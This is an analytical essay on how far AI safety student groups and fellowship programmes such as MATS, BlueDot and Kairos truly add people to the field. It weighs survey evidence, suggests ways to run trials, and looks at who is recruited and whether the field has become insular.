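A student group can count the former members who now work in AI safety, but it can't count how many of them would be doing so if the group had never existed. The difference between those two numbers is the group's counterfactual effect, and the case for funding the group depends on it. If ten former members have jobs in the field and eight would have got there anyway through a book, a friend or the news, the group has added two careers, and each one cost its funder five times what it would have if the group were responsible for all ten.

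The group may also have brought people in sooner than they would otherwise have come. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal quotes a grantmaker who credits a career grant and a fellowship with a faster start, but who "probably would've eventually found [their] way into AI governance work regardless". Two extra years are a small part of a forty-year career, but they are 40% of the time that matters to someone who thinks only the next five years count.

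Nobody has published a direct measurement of how many people student groups bring in who would not have come anyway. The usual substitute is to ask people in the field how they got there.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a survey in autumn 2020 to help it decide what to fund. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, describes the respondents as mostly people involved or interested in longtermist work, which included AI safety, biosecurity and EA community building. Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and nobody could volunteer. As a rough test, Rose asked advisers whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got 217 replies to a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

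At the start of the survey, respondents listed the four things since the age of 11 that had most increased the good they expected to do. They could name anything, and some gave answers as general as a supportive family or an altruistic temperament. About half of the 867 answers were clearly related to EA or neighbouring communities.

Respondents then rated 34 EA-linked influences, including organisations, authors, online forums and local groups. Rose gave an influence 10 points for each "helped me a lot", 3 for each "helped" and 1 for each "slightly helped", and subtracted points on the same scale when it had hindered someone. Each respondent could give the top rating to at most three influences. An influence's share of the credit was its net points divided by the total for all influences.

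On this measure, EA groups of all kinds received about 6 to 7% of the credit. Rose found that student groups accounted for 64% of the groups' points, or 76% when respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy judged more valuable counted for more. Student groups therefore received about 4 to 5% of all the credit (64% of 6% is 3.8%, and 76% of 7% is 5.3%).

The 4 to 5% is a share of the points given to the 34 influences on the list and a few that respondents wrote in, so it leaves out parents, teachers and temperament. It also doesn't mean that one respondent in 20 would have done something else without a student group, because someone whose whole career depended on a group could give it only 10 points, and could also give 10 to each of two other influences.

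The share is more impressive than it sounds, because respondents spread their credit widely. If they had credited all 34 influences equally, each would have received about 3%, and none received more than 10%. On the open question, groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, at least when Rose weighted the answers by career. But "EA groups" was a single item covering 66 different groups, while most other items covered one organisation or one author's work.

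The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned between 44% and 53% of the points that went to groups. All the other student groups shared the rest, roughly 1.5% of the total credit. Rose notes that those four groups were older than many of the others, so the gap doesn't prove that groups elsewhere work less well. Still, funders are now paying to start groups at universities that have never had one, and the survey contains very little evidence about such universities.

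### The people Open Philanthropy did not ask

Open Philanthropy mostly invited people to its survey who knew EA's ideas, or someone in the community, well enough not to find the questions strange. Someone who had come to AI safety through a computer science department, without meeting an effective altruist, was unlikely to be invited. This selection makes EA's routes into the field look more necessary than they were. Some of the advisers who chose the respondents also worked at organisations that the respondents rated.

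The advisers' networks may also partly explain the success of the four famous universities. Open Philanthropy found that 44% of respondents were current or former undergraduates at one of 15 leading universities, compared with about 15% in the broader EA Survey of 2019.

Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories". The sample excluded students whom a group had put off and those who had started towards this work and then given up. A group that recruited one student and drove two others away would look the same in the survey as a group that recruited one and drove nobody away.

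The respondents also had to remember what had influenced them, and their answers changed with the question. Open Philanthropy came first or second when people chose from a list that named it, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted. EA groups did better unprompted, moving from fourth or seventh place to first. Rose checked 50 respondents closely and found that about 20% had contradicted themselves. Their favourite from the list was an influence they had earlier left out of their top four, even though the list also included one of those four. Respondents also knew that a major funder of their field would read their answers with their names attached. Rose wasn't sure which measure was most accurate and suggested giving them about equal weight.

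The open question also has a subtler problem. Respondents had to say what had set them apart from people of similar background and ability, such as siblings or classmates. But a student who arrives at university already worried about AI will probably end up differing from those classmates with or without a group. The survey also asked whether something else would have had the same effect, which is much closer to what a funder needs to know, but the published results don't tally the answers.

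Many respondents did have an early introduction to EA or an existing interest in it. According to Open Philanthropy, 27% of those who gave an age had first encountered EA or related ideas at 18 or younger, though the median age was 20. A fair number had also founded or run the groups they credited. Some respondents said running a group had deepened their interest, but the group can't have created the interest that led someone to found it.

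Finally, Rose thought most of the influences the survey recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, before Open Philanthropy paid undergraduates to organise and before most AI safety groups existed. The survey is reasonable evidence that a few well-established EA groups mattered to people who later did this work, but it can't show whether today's AI safety groups have had a similar influence.

### What later surveys add

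Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. Bergal reports that 82 of them (25%) named a university group among their top four influences without prompting, while 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named EA's conferences. In all, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

The 5% and 25% figures are not directly comparable, because the 2020 figure is a share of the credit and the 2023 figure is a share of the people. If all 329 respondents in 2023 listed four influences, they gave 1,316 answers, and the 82 mentions of university groups make up about 6% of those. That looks broadly consistent with the 2020 result, although the 2023 answers could also include things outside EA. The 2023 survey has the same main weakness as the 2020 one, because it sampled people who had stayed or who looked likely to go on to this work.

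Only seven respondents named the Global Challenges Project, which ran the expenses-paid workshops, and five named the online AI Safety Fundamentals course, the forerunner of BlueDot Impact's courses. Both programmes were still new in 2023, so few of their participants would have had time to build careers. But the low counts are a reason to be cautious about crediting a course with everyone who takes it and later gets a job.

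The career stories that Bergal collected show how hard it is to identify a single cause. Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the AI safety group's reading group, made most of his close friends there and met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat. He then applied to MATS, the research training programme, and took time off university to work at Redwood. The group seems to have led him to make a career of an old worry, and probably sped that up by several years. It's unclear whether he would eventually have done the same without the group, because AI has been in the news so much since.

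The EA Survey covers far more people, since anyone in the movement can take it. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 25.6% of respondents put EA groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good. More people chose personal contacts (38.7%) and the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%). In *EA Survey 2022*, personal contacts were again the most common answer to where people had first heard of EA, at 22.6%, although local and university groups had become more common. These surveys depend less on who a funder's advisers know. But they still miss everyone who left, and they are about joining EA, which fewer AI safety recruits now do.

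The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) surveyed 145 members of ten groups to which it had made major grants in 2019, and judged that 86 of the members had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It then graded how much difference the group had made to each of the 86. It rated 3 cases strong, 19 moderate and 64 weak, so the effect was strong or moderate for 22 of the 145 members surveyed (15%).

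CEA's examples suggest that the grades also reflected how impressive the outcome was. The strong case was an outstanding technical researcher who thought that contact with the community had made that career more likely. The weak case was someone who had taken a job at an organisation close to EA and would not have considered it without the group, which is a larger claimed effect than the researcher's.

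CEA also had trouble separating an organiser's effect on a whole group from other causes. After Kuhan Jeyapragasan became Stanford's full-time organiser, the EA group's executive team grew to 13 people, and its introductory fellowships had 195 participants in 2020. CEA gave him much of the credit, but noted that committed graduate students had joined, others had helped, and the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative had started at about the same time.

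### Careers counted by the programmes themselves

The programmes students join afterwards publish larger numbers. Nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students have AI safety jobs, about 8% of everyone it has trained. MATS reports a rate of 80% for its earlier cohorts.

These outcomes reflect admissions as much as teaching. A programme that accepted only people who already had job offers could report a rate of 100% without changing anyone's career. MATS is selective and BlueDot teaches thousands, so MATS would have the higher rate even if neither made any difference. 80,000 Hours recognised this problem and credited BlueDot with only a tenth of each career, but that fraction was an assumption.

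Several programmes can also count the same person. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, helped to run an EA group at the University of Queensland, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, joined the MATS pilot and went to a workshop in Berkeley where he met many future colleagues. Each of these could list him as a success, and each may have helped, but the field gained only one person. He had also been reading LessWrong since high school, though he didn't expect powerful AI soon until he came across the idea again through EA around 2020.

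Even basic counts of what alumni go on to do depend on the definitions used. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader calculated from MATS's alumni analysis that, leaving out independent researchers, three alumni had gone into making AI more capable for every 100 in safety. Someone from MATS, using data that followed alumni over time, gave a ratio of one to eight, or about 12 for every 100, which is four times as high.

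A recruit who takes a job may also displace someone else, especially in research, where vacancies attract plenty of qualified applicants. If a former group member gets the job and the runner-up leaves the field, the field gains only the difference in quality between them, even if the group completely changed that member's life. A recruit who takes a generalist job adds more, because far fewer qualified people apply for those jobs. So the counterfactual effect of a campus group depends partly on which jobs its members want.

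### Would the field have grown anyway?

Stephen McAleese's estimates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* imply that the field grew by roughly 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. The number of people in technical work doubled from 300 to 600, while the number in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. A more complete count would change the totals, but it wouldn't show where the workers came from.

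The groups' effect is very hard to separate from other influences on the field, because Open Philanthropy announced its fellowships for student organisers in August 2022 and ChatGPT appeared that November. Any comparison of the field before and after the new funding would also include the effect of ChatGPT.

Two things suggest that most of the growth up to 2025 had other causes. First, the fastest-growing part was non-technical, whereas student groups mainly attract would-be researchers. Second, respondents to the 2020 survey had typically taken two to four years from first hearing of EA to being noticed by Open Philanthropy's advisers. At that speed, a student who joined a new group in autumn 2022 would have been noticed between 2024 and 2026, too late to account for much of the increase. Bergal has seen some students do useful work within a year, but they are quicker than most.

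Student interest would surely have risen without the groups, since news reports now generate for free the interest that organisers once generated with speeches and bubble tea.

This probably makes a group's first email less valuable and may make its later help more valuable. A worried student still has to find a research project, a mentor and some reason to think someone like them can do the work. If more students arrive worried, a group that is good at helping with these things can help more people. But this is a guess about what groups do well, and the growth figures fit equally well with groups mostly giving already committed students somewhere to meet.

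### Studies that could settle it

A funder could compare organisers who narrowly won a grant with organisers who narrowly missed one. The two sets should have been similar when they applied, so any later difference between their campus groups would mostly be due to the money. By August 2022, Open Philanthropy had directly evaluated 31 organisers without offering them money.

The comparison would include few organisers. Suppose 15 organisers were narrowly accepted and 15 narrowly rejected, each group had two strong members on average, and groups differed only by chance. The comparison would reliably detect an effect only if a grant added about one and a half strong members per group, an increase of about 75%. Open Philanthropy would also need a record of how close each decision had been. Some of the rejected organisers presumably ran their groups unpaid, in which case the study would measure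 the effect of paying an organiser and provide little evidence about the effect of having a group.

A lottery would work better for workshops and research programmes, which already turn people away. Staff would admit the applicants they were sure they wanted, reject those they were sure they didn't, and draw lots among the rest for the remaining places. A few years later, they would check how many winners and losers worked in AI safety. The table assumes that 10% of the losers do.

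| Winners (and as many losers) | Share of winners in the field | Apparent effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 10 points | 0 to 20 points |
| 200 | 20% | 10 points | 3 to 17 points |
| 200 | 15% | 5 points | -2 to 12 points |
| 1,000 | 15% | 5 points | 2 to 8 points |

The workshops Kairos planned for June to November 2026 had about 180 places, and Kairos would want to fill many of them without a lottery. It might therefore need two or three years of workshops to detect even a large effect. SPAR, its research programme, receives thousands of applications, so a lottery there could detect an effect sooner. Either lottery would probably understate the overall effect of the outreach, because people who lost could still take a BlueDot course or apply to MATS.

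Measuring the effect of an entire group would require randomising universities. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative could randomise the order in which it approaches the 63 leading American universities without an AI safety group, then compare students at the first 30 or so with students at the rest. This is the only one of these designs that could also detect students whom a group had put off, provided the researchers followed a sample of all students and not just members. The study would be slow because each campus would produce only a handful of AI safety careers.

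There don't appear to be any published results from studies like these. EA Market Testing's *University groups promotion* set out a plan to coordinate trials across student groups and track outcomes such as career plans and involvement after university, but it published no results for them. Its Stanford entry is still marked as awaiting a reply, and it kept its material on Chicago and MIT private.

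In a forum discussion, a member of CEA's groups team agreed that CEA was unsure how many people in its groups would have become involved anyway, but did not want to assign groups to trials. This was because groups' willingness to join CEA's programmes was one of the few signs it had that its help was useful, and compulsory trials would remove that sign. CEA also argued that experiments probably wouldn't change its mind about whether the work was worth doing, because the existing evidence was already strong enough, and it cited Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey.

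Kairos already searches for former participants who work in AI safety. As a first step, it could run the same search on applicants it narrowly rejected, which would not require a lottery or interfere with any group. These applicants would be slightly weaker on average than those it admitted, so the comparison would make Kairos look slightly more effective than it is. But if a large share of them had found jobs in the field anyway, Kairos would know that its count of around 80 former participants overstates its effect.

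## Does the outreach narrow who enters the field?

Outreach can bring new people into AI safety but still leave the field narrow if nearly all of them study computer science at a few famous universities. In 2023, a group of anonymous effective altruists complained that the movement aimed its recruitment at the kind of student it already had. The evidence for this is mixed on universities and weak on gender and ethnicity. It is strongest on skills, mostly because of what happens after students leave the campus group.

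### Where Open Philanthropy paid for groups

By June 2025, Open Philanthropy had listed 135 places where it had supported student organisers. Eight entries are city groups, and some universities appear more than once. Cambridge, for example, is listed as both "Cambridge University" and "University of Cambridge". Without the city groups and duplicates, the list has 118 universities and colleges in 33 countries or territories.

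| Region | Universities and colleges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 36% |
| Britain | 15 | 13% |
| Rest of Europe | 34 | 29% |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 7 | 6% |
| Asia and the Middle East, including Turkey | 10 | 8% |
| Africa | 5 | 4% |
| Latin America | 4 | 3% |

Most of the American institutions on the list are very selective. About 30 of the 43 admit fewer than one applicant in five, and the list includes seven of the eight Ivy League universities, along with Stanford, MIT and Caltech. The less selective ones include Louisiana State University, the University of Utah and Hunter College, a public college in New York. The list includes no community colleges or historically Black colleges. Of the 15 British institutions, 11 belong to the Russell Group of large research universities.

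Selectivity is harder to judge elsewhere. Most Dutch degree courses accept anyone with the right school-leaving diploma, so the 12 Dutch institutions are mostly not selective in the American sense. But Ateneo de Manila in the Philippines, Boğaziçi in Istanbul and the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi are among the hardest universities to enter in their countries. Funding groups at these universities makes the field more international, but the students they reach may still come from a national elite. This is less true of Lupane State University in Zimbabwe.

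The list did not become much broader as it grew. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had named 107 of the 118 universities. Six of the 11 it added over the next 14 months were private American institutions: Amherst, Bryn Mawr, Caltech, Haverford, MIT and Northwestern. Only one, the University of Buenos Aires, was outside Europe and the United States.

The list of places doesn't show how evenly the money was distributed, because Open Philanthropy reported only a total of about $7.6 million and no amounts for individual universities. The list would look the same if 20 universities had received $250,000 each and the other 98 and the eight city groups had shared the remaining $2.6 million or so, roughly $24,000 each. It also includes EA groups that may have had little to do with AI.

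The list also doesn't show how many people from each university went on to work in AI safety. Georgia Tech's group placed more than 15 members in one year, while another group on the list may have closed after a term. Surveys of individuals suggest more concentration at leading universities than the list does. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, 44% of respondents came from 15 leading universities. The wider movement is less concentrated, but in its 2024 survey almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

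Kairos's programme may be narrower geographically. Its fellows in autumn 2025 came from 11 countries, although that was one semester and Open Philanthropy's list covers about three years. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative will reach many new campuses, but it chose them from a ranking of the top 100 American universities.

### Gender and ethnicity

About 26% of the 2,078 people who answered the movement's 2024 survey were women, and 75% were white. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, and many had no connection to AI safety or to a student group. *EA Survey 2024* found about twice as many men as other respondents in every region in its geography results, so the gender imbalance isn't limited to the United States or Britain.

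Figures more specific to AI safety come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of several years of admissions to the MATS research training programme. It reads like an internal working paper. The counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* imply that women's share of applicants rose from 24% to 31% over four cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2026. About two-fifths of applicants are missing from these counts, so the trend is only approximate.

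The obvious comparison is with the subjects and jobs these people come from. The University of Oxford reports the share of women among applicants to its mathematics courses, including mathematics with computer science. Granted's company blog post *The AI Funding Gender Gap* (2026), a weaker source, has figures for AI as a whole.

| Group | Women |
|---|---|
| Respondents to the EA survey, 2024 | 26% |
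| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 31% |
| MATS applicants who met the mentors' standard, summer 2026 | 28% |
| Applicants to Oxford's mathematics courses, 2025–26 | 27.5% |
| Students offered places on those courses | 26% |
| AI workforce worldwide | 22% |
| Authors of AI research papers | 13.8% |

Few people in AI safety are women, but women appear to be about as rare in the subjects it recruits from. The comparison is rough, partly because the proportion of women varies so much by country. *A Data Story* puts women at 20% of AI talent in Germany and 35% in Singapore.

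MATS's selection process does not seem to make the gender imbalance much worse. Across the four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women met the mentors' standard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Newcomers also seem less likely to be male than the people who teach them. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about four men for every woman among its fellows and 12 for every woman among its mentors.

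Recruiters still choose which subjects to recruit from. Among 719 applicants to two earlier MATS programmes, interpretability was the research interest with the highest share of men, and AI governance the one with the highest share of women. A student group that advertised as much to law and politics students as to computer scientists would probably attract more women, so comparing AI safety only with computer science somewhat understates the outreach's responsibility for the gender imbalance.

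Ethnicity is harder to assess. The white share of the movement's survey respondents fell by more than 13 percentage points between 2017, when it was 88.5%, and 2024. A fair comparison with computer science students would need students from the same mix of countries, since white respondents are the overwhelming majority in most of Europe and Asian respondents are more common in several English-speaking countries. MATS found its own figures on race difficult to interpret because many groups were small and one cohort had a lot of missing data.

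None of these sources covers family income. Ending undergraduate stipends may have left some students unable to afford to organise a group, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### A pipeline built for researchers

In 2025, Chris Clay argued that AI safety's training programmes select and produce researchers, although the field has a greater shortage of people who do other work. Clay had completed Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for pre-university students, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully to further programmes. After about 30 hours of research, Clay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and none of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

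Clay thought this wasted talent. Someone better at research than 94% of people might still fail to get a research fellowship, but could be better than 99% at government work or advocacy. With few programmes for those jobs, that person may give up. Many of the people who do policy work or run organisations entered the field as researchers, so they may be using their second-best skill. Newcomers see that most programmes are for researchers and conclude that research is the way to enter the field.

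Employers may add to the problem. Clay imagined two candidates for a management job. One became a research manager after going through MATS. The other has an MBA and years of experience managing people at a technology company, and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay expected many employers to see the first as more committed, even if the second had put a lot of effort into AI safety outside work.

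A reader with long experience of hiring said they would also choose the first candidate, but for a different reason. They could teach a technical person to manage, but could not teach a manager enough of the technical side to set good priorities. Another reader, a mathematician and former civil servant, agreed. They had taught mathematics to non-technical people at an EA organisation, and all the students dropped out. This is a good argument for hiring researchers to manage research, but a weaker one for hiring them to lobby legislators, run events or talk to journalists.

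Clay's evidence for what the field needs is weaker than the count of fellowships. It included a survey of 25 EA leaders, apparently Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, in which the leaders ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement highest. The survey was about EA in general, and an attempt to ask other organisations similar questions got only seven replies. But Kairos and Constellation reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after talking to employers.

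People with careers in other fields can face a different obstacle. In the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one reader had heard from several people considering a move into the field who had faced the objection that they were "too rigid and rule-bound". Another complained that many employers want start-up experience and don't recognise the same skills learned elsewhere. These are anecdotes, but they concern people who were already interested, so more outreach would not help them.

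Some programmes have started to change. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists a track for founders, generalists and people who build up the field, and says that "the bottleneck is increasingly organizational".

Even among researchers, the range of methods is narrow. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research that collects data directly from people, for example through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. Such studies could show whether chatbots make users dependent or erode their skills, which is hard to learn by testing a model alone.

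Participants rated how useful different methods would be against four risks. For serious and imminent risks, researchers who study AI in its social setting rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than methods without human subjects. Technical researchers also preferred studies of people, but their preference was 0.32 points weaker. For risks further in the future, everyone's preference shrank by about 0.33 points, which would leave technical researchers almost indifferent (0.09 points). Technical researchers also worked with other disciplines less often than anyone else.

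Bo and colleagues write that AI safety fellowships "currently reflect the field's methodological insularity" and recommend adding tracks for research with human participants. This is their judgement, and they did not compare what fellowships teach. They have all done such research themselves, and they recruited their sample mainly through one conference. They think the sample probably understates resistance to such work, because the most sceptical researchers were less likely to take part.

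Their interviews also suggest that fellowships are not the main cause. Several junior researchers said their university supervisors had discouraged studies of people or did not see the point of them. Cost is another factor, since one interviewee put a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had planned a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost $300,000. A student group may narrow its members' methods just as much by sending them to an ordinary computer science department as by sending them to an AI safety fellowship.

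### Getting into MATS

A student group that welcomes everyone can have little effect on who enters the field if the next programme takes only a few of its members. In *Summer 2025*, MATS told applicants that "all backgrounds and levels of experience are welcome", with no need for prior work on AI safety. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, 804 reached the final stage and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Kidd had earlier put the acceptance rate at about 15%, and said that many of those rejected were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

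Most of the successful applicants wanted to do experimental work on AI systems. Applicants could choose several tracks, and of the 126 people with offers, 107 had included empirical research and 17 had included policy and strategy. There was one offer for every 16 people interested in empirical research and one for every 26 interested in policy. Policy students can apply to other fellowships, so they may still be able to enter the field.

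The scoring rules also favoured people who already worked on related problems. For the empirical track, a language model graded each application, with research skills worth 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience closely matched the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants each got 80 out of 100 in all three categories, the one with closely related experience would keep a score of 80, while the one from a distant field would fall to 64. The rule makes it harder for people to bring in methods from outside, though a mentor with ten weeks to finish a project may reasonably prefer someone who needs less training.

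Applicants with connections to the field were also more likely to succeed. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation made at least one research stream's final list, compared with 7.2% of those without one. Applicants with such referees were probably stronger in other ways, and the reference had only a modest association with success among those who reached the final stage.

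There were similar gaps on other measures:

- People who had applied before made a final list 15.2% of the time, and first-time applicants 6.2%, according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*. Most of this gap arose in the earlier stages.
- Applicants also had to rank the risks from AI, and MATS compared their answers with its own reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of the fifth who matched it best made a final list, compared with 3.8% of the fifth who matched it worst.

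Someone who has spent a year in a well-connected student group is more likely to have a suitable referee and to know which risks the field worries about most. This puts newcomers without a group at a disadvantage, including many of the people broader outreach is supposed to reach.

MATS applications do not predict performance well, which makes selection this tight harder to defend. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who was admitted, but in three cohorts they had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. These figures cover only people MATS admitted, so they understate how well applications would separate strong candidates from weak ones in the whole pool. Even so, MATS probably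 turns away many people who would have done as well as those it accepts, and it has little basis for fine distinctions among the best applicants.

More places would help, and MATS now runs three programmes a year, partly to increase capacity. But MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 over the same four cohorts. Student groups are also helping to find more applicants.

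### How selective should recruiters be?

The main argument for concentrating on selective universities is efficiency. Their admissions offices have already picked out students with strong academic records, and a group there is more likely to find the handful of committed members it needs. If most of the value of extra researchers comes from the top 10%, as Kairos and Constellation suspect, a funder with limited staff has good reason to start where such students are easiest to find. Groups at four famous universities did well in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which seems to support this argument, but their success was partly a result of the extra attention funders had already given some of them.

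Hiring people you already know also saves time, but it disadvantages people outside the network. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, is quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* as saying that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, warns that a small and homogeneous community scrutinises its own ideas too little.

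The efficiency argument was stronger in 2022, when the field was short of researchers. The field now needs generalists, and there is less reason to think an elite computer science department is the best place to find them.

A movement that wants public support has another reason to recruit widely. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that Congress will regulate AI in some form, and that the law will reflect whichever groups have organised. The article cites a 2025 survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. If the survey is right, the field has few women even though they are more likely than men to support it.

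Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He thinks AI safety's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. Such a movement might also rally around data centres or child safety and drop catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety faced a small version of the first danger when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

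Leicht and McCoy are mostly arguing about politics, and student groups do not have to choose between them. A group that wants to place members in MATS needs a few very capable students and a lot of mentoring. One that wants voters and future officials to understand AI risk needs many more members, who can stay in their own careers. Most campus groups are set up to place members in AI safety work. Kairos's count of former participants working full-time in AI safety and a group's list of placements would both leave out members who learned about AI risk and stayed in other careers.

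Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a fellowship for people who make videos about AI safety, complains that the field rarely tries anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. Nobody can prove that broader recruitment works until someone tries it. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative could start with a few large public universities outside the top 100 and see how many of their students join and what kinds of work they later do.

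## Does the outreach narrow what the field thinks?

The range of backgrounds in a field is not a reliable guide to the range of opinions. Critics who call AI safety an echo chamber usually claim that people in the field agree too much, that shared donors and friendships cause the agreement, and that campus groups pass it on to students. Any of these claims could be true without the others. There is good evidence that AI safety is separate from AI ethics and that its members have close ties to each other, but almost none about how campus courses affect students' opinions.

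### Two separate fields

The best measurement of the gap between the fields comes from a 2026 conference paper, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model check every paper that contained at least one. This left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list, so three safety keywords and one ethics keyword gave a score of 0.75. Papers that scored 1 counted as safety (45%), those that scored 0 as ethics (46%), and the rest as mixed (9%).

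Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and of those that involved an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher. These three percentages fit together exactly if everyone was counted as either a safety or an ethics researcher, but not both. Yet 51% of the researchers with at least two papers had published work that matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller apparently left these people out or assigned each to one side, and either choice would hide some of the contact between the fields.

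Roytburg and Miller found that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through co-authors in five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. This is better evidence of separation than the figure behind their warning that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, but a few prolific people hold most research networks together, and the top 1% still lay on 53% of the chains when the labels were random.

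The fields are therefore separate, though the headline figure may overstate by how much. We can infer little from this about whether people within either field agree. Chemists rarely write papers with historians, but that doesn't mean chemists agree with each other about chemistry. Roytburg and Miller call their result a measure of social and institutional separation. Their data also leave out unreviewed papers and forum posts, where people in AI safety do much of their arguing.

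### What people in AI safety disagree about

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that talk of two camps hides the disagreements within each. People who work on AI's risks disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether it is dangerous to let anyone download powerful models, and whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. They also disagree about how much anyone can change the course of a technology that companies and countries are racing to build.

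This last question affects what people in AI safety think should happen next. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. Boaz Barak teaches AI safety at Harvard and works at OpenAI, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence. A student who asked both men whether to take a job at OpenAI would presumably get very different answers. Others take positions in between, including the AI company employees who used *Pacing the Frontier* to ask for a slowdown.

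Estimates of the danger also vary widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. But LeCun is a critic of AI safety, and people who share his view have little reason to join the field, so the open disagreement within it is mostly among people who already think the danger deserves serious work.

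Some agreement of this kind is unavoidable, since nearly all cancer researchers think cancer is worth treating. But nobody doubts that cancer exists, whereas outsiders dispute AI safety's founding premise. Researchers in a field can argue fiercely about strategy and still rarely hear from anyone who thinks they are working on the wrong problem.

### Money, friendship and interpretability

An article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes how the field's money, jobs and friendships overlap. For example, the founder and several researchers of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, came from leading AI companies, and METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, founded. When the article appeared, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center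 for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

The people Transformer spoke to generally thought that those involved handled such conflicts in good faith. A larger concern in the article is that people who live and work this close together may mistake groupthink for truth. Their forums can reinforce the problem. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

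All this gives people in the field many chances to influence each other, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind because of a grant or a friend. Donors can also produce agreement without persuading anybody, by funding people who already share their views. Open Philanthropy did this openly when it looked for student organisers committed to its goals.

The clearest example of clustering is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain in detail how a neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the field's attractions in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some language-processing researchers complained that the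 new trainees ignored mainstream academic work and kept rediscovering existing methods.

Interpretability is a research method, though, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still use it. Hendrycks, a prominent person in AI safety, was also able to publicly attack work that donors and a leading company favour. In the week Transformer published its article, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. Funders and companies can evidently steer many newcomers towards the same topic, at least for a while, but they have not silenced its critics.

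### Talking apes and scheming machines

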